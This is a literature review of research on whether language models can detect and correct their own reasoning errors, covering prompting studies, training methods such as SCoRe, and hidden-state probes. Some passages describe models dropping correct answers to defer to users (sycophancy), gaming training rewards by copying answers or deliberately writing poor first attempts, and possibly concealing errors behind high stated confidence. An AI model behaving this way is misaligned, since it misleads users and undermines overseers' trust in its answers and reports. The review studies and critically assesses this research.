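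### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as putting words in alphabetical order or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, human annotators marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, and was right 52.9% of the time overall when it judged each step in turn.

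More thorough checking didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 had to reason about each step before judging it, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on the object-tracking puzzles but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. Across models, methods that required more output also led to more reports of mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgment gives the model another chance to make a false report.

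To test repair, they went back to the marked step, had PaLM 2 write a different version of it, and let the model continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when they went back to a random step. Knowing the location helped a good deal, but for every kind of puzzle most wrong answers stayed wrong. This is also correction only in a loose sense, because the model never had to work out what was wrong. The procedure discarded the bad step and sampled up to eight replacements until one was different.

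The experiment also tests self-correction only partly, since four of the five models were looking for errors in PaLM 2's work, not their own. Li (2026) has since divided the problem into detecting, locating and correcting an error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that Li found that weaker models correct more of their own errors than stronger ones do.

### When a user merely objects

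If models judge their answers poorly, a doubtful remark might be enough to make them change those answers. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered classification questions, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points.

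When asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?", models abandoned 21% of their right answers and 31% of their wrong ones. With "I don't think so, are you sure?", they abandoned 54% and 69%. The formula from the previous section gives a *d*′ between about 0.3 and 0.4 for each of the five challenges, though these values are rough because they come from averages over different models and tasks. As with Yang and colleagues' three prompts, the wording seems mostly to change how readily models give up an answer.

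Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Laban and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that models are less certain when they are wrong, but blind re-answering can also produce a gap of that size.

It's also debatable whether the challenge counts as outside information. A person who says "I don't think so" usually has a reason, so a model that gives the objection some weight isn't necessarily judging its own work badly. In the FlipFlop experiment, the user had no such reason, and some challenges claimed false authority, such as a PhD in linguistics. The experiment therefore measures deference as well as self-assessment. Laban and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy, meaning the model goes along with the user at the expense of accuracy.

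### Which claims had a fair test

By 2024, dozens of papers on self-correction had reported conflicting results. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, sorted them by what their experiments could establish. A test of whether a model can correct itself unaided has to meet two main conditions. It can't use information that would be unavailable in practice, such as the right answer, and it has to start from the best first answer the model can give with the same resources.

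Several well-known results fail one of these conditions:

- RCI used the right answers to decide when to stop, so it never risked spoiling a right answer.
- Reflexion, on HotpotQA, built its feedback from a comparison with the right answer.
- Self-Refine, on mathematics, coding and dialogue, used weak instructions or faulty examples for the first answer but proper ones for the revision.

Reflexion's results on games and coding hold up better. Kamoi and colleagues accept them as a fair test of correction with outside help, because feedback from playing the game or running the code can't easily be used before a first attempt exists. A web search can be, so a method that searches only when revising puts the first answer at an unfair disadvantage.

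They concluded that no major study had shown prompted models correcting themselves under fair conditions on general tasks, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also found good evidence that models can correct their work with reliable outside feedback or after extensive training to do so.

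Kamoi and colleagues also argue that anyone who claims models can't correct themselves should use strong review prompts. They note that most studies, including Huang and colleagues', used simple ones. Their survey covers work up to May 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

### Prompts that presuppose an error

The simplest review prompt in the 2023 experiments, used with GPT-3.5, was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." This wording is leading, because a model that follows it has to find something wrong even when nothing is. The prompt can still help. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the missing guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice. After the review it got the right total, $24, but it identified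 the 0.75 as the mistake, although the question had given that number.

Huang and colleagues did try neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. One prompt told the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and another asked it to verify the answer and explain. With the best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got one fewer question right out of 200 on each test after two rounds. But when Llama 2 was asked to verify and explain, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA dropped from 64.0% to 24.0% in the first round. Leading prompts may therefore explain some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. The paper reports no neutral prompt for GPT-3.5, including on the test where that model lost the most accuracy.

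Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this more directly on newer open-weight models. Eleven models reviewed the same first answers to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions under five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, and fell least under the neutral instruction. Under stronger pressure to change, the models replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

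### Gains from newer models

A different reply is that the 2023 models weren't good enough. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had six models criticise and correct their own answers on eight sets of questions. All five conventional models lost accuracy on average, by 1.8 to 5.1 points, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini gained 3.3.

That average combines large gains and large losses. O1-mini gained 24.0 points on college mathematics and 19.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. It lost 28.0 points on the science and engineering part of MMLU and 23.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

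The two largest gains also started from strangely low scores. On ARC, o1-mini's first answers were right 68.1% of the time, while the other five models scored between 86.7% and 94.3%. On college mathematics, its first answers were right 20.1% of the time, while the others scored at least 40.1%. Revision raised o1-mini's scores to about where the other models had started. The first answers may have had a separate problem, such as the unreadable formatting that Chen and colleagues measured. On the remaining sets, o1-mini's scores fell by about 2.9 points on average. RealCritic is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models are better at correcting themselves.

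Zhang's main experiment covers 29 open-weight models, including several reasoning models, on BoolQ, GSM8K and a test of causal inference. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output corrected 130 wrong answers and made 44 right answers wrong. Blindly answering again would have produced equal numbers. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 and made 31 wrong on the same questions, but about half of its first traces had hit a token limit, so the experiment compares unfinished reasoning with more unfinished reasoning.

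The biggest gain on GSM8K again started from a suspiciously low score. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but its predecessor scored 71.0% on first answers in Yang and colleagues' tests. A second attempt can easily look good after such a poor first one. Zhang also warns that complete question-by-question records were available for only two GSM8K runs, those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-3-7B.

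### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

The best recent evidence for intrinsic self-correction comes from problems where a model can test its answer against explicit rules. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on 234 Boolean satisfiability problems, which give a list of logical conditions and ask for a set of true and false values that meets them all. Such a set can be very hard to find but is straightforward to check. All five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, with no correct answers changed to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97.0% to 100%.

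Across the 23 tasks in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, revision tended to help more on tasks that two language-model judges rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those they rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). It tended to hurt on tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film.

This fits the exception that Kamoi and colleagues made for easily checked tasks, but the experiment doesn't fully meet their requirements for a fair test. On the satisfiability problems, only the revision prompt told the models to go through the conditions one at a time. On the open-ended BBEH questions, the first prompt asked for a short answer, while the revision prompt invited the model to reason. Some of the gain may therefore come from working through the problem properly for the first time. The paper also doesn't compare revision with majority voting,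 so extra attempts might have done as well. Still, revision spoiled almost no correct answers on the satisfiability problems, which would be unlikely if the models were just blindly answering again.

A gain in accuracy can mean very little when answers are hard to check. The same study used 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 right at first. When it revised its answers, it changed 17 of those (77%) to wrong answers and corrected 22 others. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but a difference of 22 to 17 could easily be due to chance.

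### What remains in dispute

Much of the original disagreement turned out to be about different claims. Huang and colleagues showed that prompting several 2023 models to review their reasoning didn't improve it. A gain in a model trained to revise doesn't contradict that, and Kamoi and colleagues already accepted that training could make a difference. Newer methods such as SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its first answer, bear on the separate question of whether training helps.

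There is also fairly wide agreement that models do better when an answer is easy to check. It is still unclear how many useful tasks are like that. A satisfiability problem contains everything needed to check a proposed solution, but many factual questions don't.

What counts as "outside information" is less settled. A user's objection may or may not carry information, and a review prompt can contain instructions that the first prompt lacked. Even an oracle label used only to stop the process gives the model information, because the model has to revise only when its answer is wrong. Studies that define outside information differently can report opposite conclusions from similar behaviour.

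Good outside feedback isn't always enough for a model to correct its errors, either. With oracle labels, GPT-4 still failed to correct 29 of its 36 wrong CommonsenseQA answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, described earlier, found similar resistance to correction in newer models.

None of this work covers the strongest current systems. Zhang excluded commercial frontier models, and a brief literature search in October 2026 found no tests of intrinsic self-correction on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The nearest results are for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Outside the satisfiability problems, it gained 1.4 points on the open-ended BBEH questions, from 80.9% to 82.3%, and 1.1 points on the multiple-choice ones, though the latter gain wasn't statistically significant.

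## Whether training makes models better at correcting themselves

Huang and colleagues prompted models to revise but didn't train them to do it. Training can change how a model revises, but a higher score after training doesn't prove that it has. The score may rise because the model gives better first answers, corrects more of its wrong answers, or changes fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues, for example, found that training on reasoning traces with a lot of re-checking mainly improves first answers.

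### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

Suppose a model makes two attempts at each question, and training rewards it when the second attempt is right. One version gets 60% of its first attempts right and always repeats its first answer as its second. Another gets only 50% of its first attempts right, but corrects a fifth of its wrong answers and keeps all its right ones. Both get 60% of their second attempts right and receive the same reward, although the first version never checks its answers.

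In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a model only for its second attempt. Both attempts got better, but the difference between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. The researchers explain that a model can do equally well on the training questions by learning to improve its first answer or by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone. Repeating the first answer also improves the second score immediately, by 11.2 percentage points in the case of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which before training scored 52.6% on MATH-500 at the first attempt and 41.4% after revising.

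Rewarding a single attempt didn't teach revision either. It raised first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%, but revising then lowered it to 59.4%.

Training on examples of good revisions helped only a little. Kumar and colleagues paired wrong answers with right ones and fine-tuned the model to write the right answer after seeing the wrong one. Revising then raised the model's score by 1.8 points. When they added examples in which a right answer stays right, the model's revisions no longer fixed or spoiled any answers on the test. The mistakes in the examples also differed from those the trained model made. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

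### How SCoRe discourages copying

SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed in response, also uses two attempts. After the first, the model is told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct any error there is. The instruction is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong. During training, a program scores both attempts against the known answer, but at test time the model has to judge for itself whether its first answer is right.

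The first of two training stages rewards the model's second attempt and penalises first attempts that drift from the original model's. The model therefore can't raise its score by answering better the first time and copying the result.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = *α* × (second score − first score)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is 10. Ignoring a small penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the second attempt earns 11 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, 0 if both attempts are wrong, and −10 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

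### Where SCoRe's gain came from

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python programs. In HumanEval, the coding test, programs are scored on whether they pass hidden checks. The paper mostly reports wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong as shares of all questions, so the rates below are calculated from those shares.

| Test | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Spoil rate |
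|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH-500, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, before SCoRe | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

Training raised accuracy after revision on mathematics by 23.0 points. Of those, 7.4 came from better first attempts, 14.4 from spoiling fewer correct answers, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The model spoiled 7 correct answers, down from 79, and fixed 29 wrong ones, up from 23. So it mostly learned to leave correct answers alone. Some of the damage it learned to avoid came from the revision instruction, since the untrained model's accuracy fell by only 1.0 point when it revised with the prompts from Self-Refine.

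Still, the trained model wasn't just copying or blindly answering again. It repaired 29 answers and spoiled 7, and a split that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000 if the two outcomes were equally likely. The method also beat majority voting when both used 32 responses per question. A vote among independent attempts gained 7.4 points, while 16 attempts followed by a revision of each gained 10.5.

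On coding, training made first attempts slightly worse but raised the net benefit of revising from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Of that 9.2-point increase, 7.3 points came from repairing more wrong answers and 1.9 from spoiling fewer correct ones.

The flip counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so they don't show whether the model got better at noticing errors or only at fixing them. The evidence for each part of the method is also fairly thin. Revision on MATH-500 gained 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage (a difference of 11 questions), and 2.6 without the bonus (a difference of 9).

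SCoRe showed early on that training can make intrinsic self-correction improve a model's answers. It used models that predate the current generation of reasoning models, and a second prompt always triggered the revision.

### Copying and other shortcuts in later work

The copying problem also appears in other kinds of task. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart. When training optimised both attempts together, the model repeated its first attempt in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of the charts.

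Adding a bonus for improvement made results worse because the model began to write extremely poor first attempts, which are easy to improve on. SCoRe's bonus rewards repairing a wrong answer far more than keeping a right one, but SCoRe gives the first attempt no credit for what the second one earns, so a bad first attempt only loses reward. *MM-ReCoder* got better results by first training only the second attempt and then training both.

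*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) found that models that process images rarely changed their answers within a single response under ordinary reinforcement learning. At most 0.3% of samples went from wrong to right, even when the researchers inserted "Wait" to prompt a second look, and changes from right to wrong were rare too. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and these models produced almost no successful corrections. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in Korean, where reinforcement learning didn't produce self-correction in models that reasoned poorly in the language.

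Training can also make a model revise more often without making it revise better. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how models recover when researchers push them off topic by altering their internal states. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of recovery made it try again more often, but the share of those attempts that improved the response stayed flat.

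In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to backtrack in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Half of their 500,000 training examples showed a partial solution, a planted error and then a special marker meaning "go back". The models saw the planted errors but were not trained to produce them, so that they would learn only to respond to mistakes.

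This training barely helped the 1-billion-parameter model when it wrote out a single solution. The model solved 28.9% of the puzzles, compared with 28.6% after training on correct solutions alone. The 3-billion-parameter model got worse, at 27.6% compared with 34.0%. The large gains came from a search procedure that sampled 32 continuations and chose among them. With it, the smaller model reached 70.7% without going back and 73.5% when it could go back once. The marker may well have helped to filter out bad continuations, but Yang, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy, not how often the marker followed a real error.

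### Training a model to judge its own solutions

A more direct approach is to reward the judgment itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters write eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A program marked the solutions, and training then rewarded the model for correctly judging whether a solution was right, but not for solving problems. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would be rewarded no more often than guessing.

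For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, on right answers. This barely improved the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions, which went from 45.6% to 46.0%, whereas training on judgments raised it to 62.3%. For the largest model, however, the two methods led to similar accuracy, 68.8% and 69.5%. The claim that learning to solve problems doesn't improve verification therefore holds better for the small models than for the large one.

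Training on judgments also made all three models about as good at solving problems as ordinary training did, with average accuracy across six mathematics tests differing by at most 1.5 points. The largest model used only about a quarter as many tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to the models checking their work only when they detect a likely error, but the models could also simply be checking less.

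The researchers tested their explanation on 1,545 problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote the opening steps of existing solutions to include mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. According to the paper, the model trained in judgment reached the right answer much more often than the original model, while the model with ordinary training barely improved on the original. Better general problem-solving is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two trained models did about equally well on ordinary problems.

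The test doesn't isolate error detection, though, because a model that ignored the opening steps and started again would also do well. The paper doesn't describe a matching set of openings without mistakes, like the one Kou and colleagues used, so we can't tell whether the model changed course because of the mistake. It also doesn't report repairs and spoils.

Some further evidence suggests that the judgments contain useful information. Counting the smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions in a majority vote raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. With ordinary training, counting the verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%.

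### Training on critiques that led to right answers

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models answer questions and then critique their own answers. They kept only the critiques that ended in the right answer, whether by correcting a mistake or by confirming a correct solution, and fine-tuned the models on them. The best mixture had two corrections for every confirmation.

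They then used reinforcement learning in which another language model scored the reflections in each trace from 0 to 10. A reflection that rejected a correct step or approved a wrong one could score at most 2. This addresses the weakness in ordinary training, because a needless or mistaken doubt now lowers the reward even if the final answer is right. It also makes training depend on how well the scoring model can spot errors.

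A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output averaged 58.5% accuracy on four tests. Its average rose to 61.7% after fine-tuning and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary solutions instead gave 59.1%. These scores are for single responses, so the gains could come from better initial reasoning, better revision within the trace, or both.

Wang and colleagues do report changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong in a separate test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The first answers came from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 7 right. Before training, the reviewing model repaired 1 wrong answer and spoiled 2 right ones. After fine-tuning it repaired 4 and spoiled 1, and after reinforcement learning it repaired 9 and spoiled 1, so nearly all of the improvement came from repairs.

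But the reviewing model was much better at these problems than the model whose work it reviewed. On its own, it solved 55.6% of them before training and 63.1% after, but only 20.0% and 50.0% of its reviews ended with a correct answer. It would have got more right by solving the problems from scratch, so the repairs don't show that it found the errors. Training may mainly have made it less likely to accept the answer it was given.

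The paper's main measure of reflection, the "effective reflection ratio," can rise even if the reflections do nothing. It is the share of reflective words that occur in responses with a correct final answer, so it can rise just because more answers are correct.

### Double-Checker

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested whether reasoning models could criticise their own finished solutions. They prompted two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to check their previous solutions to AIME problems for errors and conclude "right" or "wrong". The smaller model produced informative critiques in 0% of cases and the larger in 8.5%.

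Those figures measure only whether the response tried to judge the earlier answer. (In the paper's appendix, a critique without such a judgment counts as "informative", presumably a slip for "uninformative".) The smaller model never gave the requested verdict, so the figures don't show how accurate its verdicts would have been. Accuracy after the second round still rose slightly, from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger.

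Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples, some of them ordinary solutions and the rest critiques by stronger models. The stronger models had information on whether each answer was right, and instructions not to mention having it. If the answer was wrong, the example also included a revised solution with the right answer. After this training, each model answers a question, criticises a summary of its solution, and stops if it judges the answer correct. Otherwise it tries again, for up to three rounds in the smaller model and one in the larger.

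| Model and test | Before training | First answer after training | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 57.3% | 66.4% |
| 7B, GPQA | 20.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 72.1% | 77.7% | 79.8% |

The smaller model's gain on AIME came almost entirely from revision. Better first answers account for 5.6 points of the larger model's 7.7-point gain. The paper reports only net accuracy after each round, so the models could have corrected many wrong answers while spoiling some right ones, or corrected fewer and spoiled none. The paper also doesn't compare revision with a majority vote using the same number of tokens, although three rounds of revision nearly doubled the smaller model's token use on AIME.

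### Unfamiliar tasks

None of these four projects reports repair and spoil rates in a subject far from its training data. SCoRe comes closest because its coding model trained on one set of short Python problems and improved on another. Kumar and colleagues also found that a model can get better at correcting another model's work without getting better at correcting its own. Fine-tuning on paired answers raised success at fixing PaLM 2's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but the same model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

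Chen, Wang and colleagues trained and tested only on mathematics and left other subjects as an open question. Wang and colleagues also trained on mathematics, and their 7-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA's science questions rose from 47.1% to 57.0%. That is a substantial gain on unfamiliar material, but they again measured single responses and did not count what the model revised.

Double-Checker's gains on GPQA are probably smaller than they look. The smaller model started at 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Wang and colleagues measured the same model at 47.1% before extra training, higher than the 44.4% it reached with Double-Checker. The two teams generated answers with different settings, and many of the first answers in Xu and colleagues' test may have been incomplete or unreadable. The larger model rose from 50.5% to 66.3%, but without the training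 it reached 63.6% when the researchers prompted it to think again.

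## What a model's internal states register about its own errors

When a model leaves a wrong answer alone, the mistake may have left no trace in its internal states, or it may have left one that didn't affect what the model wrote next. Counts of repairs and spoils can't distinguish these cases, but probing the internal states can help.

### Training and testing a probe

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a hidden state. To build a probe, researchers have the model solve a set of problems, save the hidden state at a chosen point in each trace, and label each trace right or wrong. They then fit a small classifier to the saved states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

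probability of error = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting changes the probe but not the model. The researchers then test the probe on new problems, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise a few hundred examples.

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairings of a wrong answer with a right one, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

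Like *d*′, the AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. If the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a *d*′ of 1.26 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81. If the threshold of such a probe is set to flag half of the wrong answers, it also flags about 10% of the right ones. When one answer in ten is wrong, nearly two-thirds of the answers it flags are right.

### Right and wrong answers within a trace

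Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open-weight reasoning models. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out any candidate answer in each chunk and compared it with the known answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into neighbouring chunks that had one. The probes read the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk.

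For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH-500, 0.80 on AIME problems and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K still reached 0.80 on MATH-500, but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

The probes' accuracy ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on the model and question set, but these figures can mislead because most candidate answers were right in many of the tests. The GSM8K probe for QwQ-32B was 83% accurate, yet it classified almost every answer as right, so labeling every answer right would have been about as accurate. The Llama model's probe was more informative. It was 80% accurate on MATH-500, where the paper's other figures imply that about 70% of the answers were right. It identified roughly 60% of the wrong answers and misclassified 12% of the right ones.

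Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict the answer's correctness before the model had written it. On MATH-500, the Llama probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway, and 5 points lower just before the end. The AUROC also rose over the chunk. Because the model hasn't written the answer yet, an early signal may reflect either a mistake in the working so far or a forecast based on something else, such as the difficulty of the question.

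### A signal in the first step

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report an even earlier signal in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained probes on nine models, only one of them a reasoning model. Their main example is Qwen2.5-3B, a conventional model that they prompted to solve problems in numbered steps. A probe that read the end of the complete solution had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. In a smaller sample of 89 traces, a probe that read only the first step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for complete traces.

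A classifier given the text of the first step reached only 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals its errors, but their text classifier only used word frequencies. In one example, a farmer collects 260 litres of milk a day, and the model multiplies by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. A reader can see that error, but a word-frequency classifier probably can't. The gap therefore shows that the hidden states are more informative than word counts, which is a much weaker claim than concealment.

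The probe's estimates also conflicted with the model's stated confidence. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong traces, the rating was at least 4 while the probe's estimated chance of error was above 50%.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a better text classifier, using two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. The classifier used eleven features of the trace, including how often the model checked or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both. The hidden states therefore provided only a little more information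 than these crude text features.

### Error or difficulty?

If a model usually fails at geometry and succeeds at arithmetic, a probe that merely recognises geometry will appear to detect errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that a probe's score is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a classifier using features of the prompt.

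Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes the problem precise by splitting the pairs of right and wrong attempts that an AUROC compares:

AUROC = *λ* × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − *λ*) × (AUROC between questions)

Here *λ* is the share of pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. A score based only on the question gives every attempt at that question the same value, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5. If researchers collect one attempt per question, *λ* is zero, and question difficulty alone could produce the whole result.

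A predictor of correctness can score well by tracking only how hard each question is. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeeded. This score used neither the wording of the question nor the trace, but its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut then reconstructed an earlier probe experiment using solutions from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 across questions. Within the 22 questions that had enough right and wrong attempts, it was 0.496, no better than chance. Follow-up tests found some information about individual attempts, but it was weak on average and concentrated in three of the questions.

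Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by generating five attempts at each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In three conventional models, the wrong attempts had error scores 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher, but in Qwen2.5-14B the gap was only 0.13. In the one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the wrong attempts scored 0.30 standard deviations lower. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, so that reversal could easily be chance. Bulut points out that this control also used complete traces, so the first-step figure of 0.79 remains uncontrolled. Difficulty is an especially plausible explanation for that figure, because the model may not have made a mistake by the first step.

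Zhang and colleagues report no such control, although their traces often contain several candidate answers to the same question. Bulut predicts that adding the control would substantially shrink their results.

Hidden states can carry some information about a particular attempt at a question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. On 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). A classifier using the question's features and the model's token probabilities ranked only 52% of the pairs correctly. Still, a figure like 0.95 across questions probably overstates how much information hidden states carry about a particular attempt.

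Predicting that an attempt will fail is also different from locating the error. Subhnil and colleagues cut traces at many points and had the model continue from each point several times. In some wrong traces, continuations could still reach the right answer until a particular step, after which almost none did. For the larger model, the probe gave 81% of those traces at least a 50% chance of being right. It made the same mistake on 47% of the wrong traces from which the model could still have recovered at every point tested.

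They also trained probes to find the decisive step. No single probe beat a rule that always picked a step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The decisive step's location was uncertain, since it was estimated from 4 to 16 continuations at each point. A better probe or cleaner labels might still reveal a signal.

### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a more general signal in Qwen3-8B, an estimate of whether the model's current approach will succeed. They built it from a guessing game, not from right and wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule, averaged Qwen's hidden states over the text following the dash,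 and subtracted the average over the text preceding it. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the "value" of any other text is how closely its hidden states align with that direction.

The direction came from a word game, but it was also informative about mathematics. After Qwen attempted 455 AIME questions, the researchers asked it whether it thought each answer was correct. Value just before the reply separated the answers Qwen usually endorsed from those it didn't, with an AUROC above 0.75. This links value to the model's stated confidence, which may differ from its actual accuracy. Traces with a phrase such as "wait" or "hmm" had lower value on average, and value dropped sharply just before the phrase.

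Jiang and colleagues then altered the hidden states as the model wrote. When they pushed value up, fewer traces contained such phrases, and the model more often said that a partial solution would lead to the right answer. Pushing value down had the opposite effects. Unlike a probe's AUROC, this is causal evidence that something along this direction influences whether the model expresses doubt. But the experiment counted traces with at least one of these phrases, so it doesn't show whether the extra doubts were about actual mistakes.

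Value also responds to things other than error. Replacing a program's variable names with single letters lowered its value more consistently than introducing bugs or syntax errors did, even though the renamed program should still work. Training the model to prefer a certain word raised that word's value. When the researchers asked the model to use the word in its variable names, it wrote code with fewer explanatory comments, as it did when they raised value directly. The direction therefore seems closer to a measure of the model's confidence than of correctness.

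### Encoded information and used information

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that it uses, and information available to it when it assesses its own conclusions. A probe tests only whether the model contains the information. Researchers use known answers to find a pattern in the model's internal states, but later layers may not respond to it.

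Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models contain information about correctness that they don't use efficiently. They stopped the Llama model as soon as the probe rated a candidate answer at least 85% likely to be right. This saved about 24% of the tokens, with accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% without early stopping, so the model had evidently continued for longer than it needed to. But a probe that only recognised easy questions could also save tokens, by stopping the model early on those.

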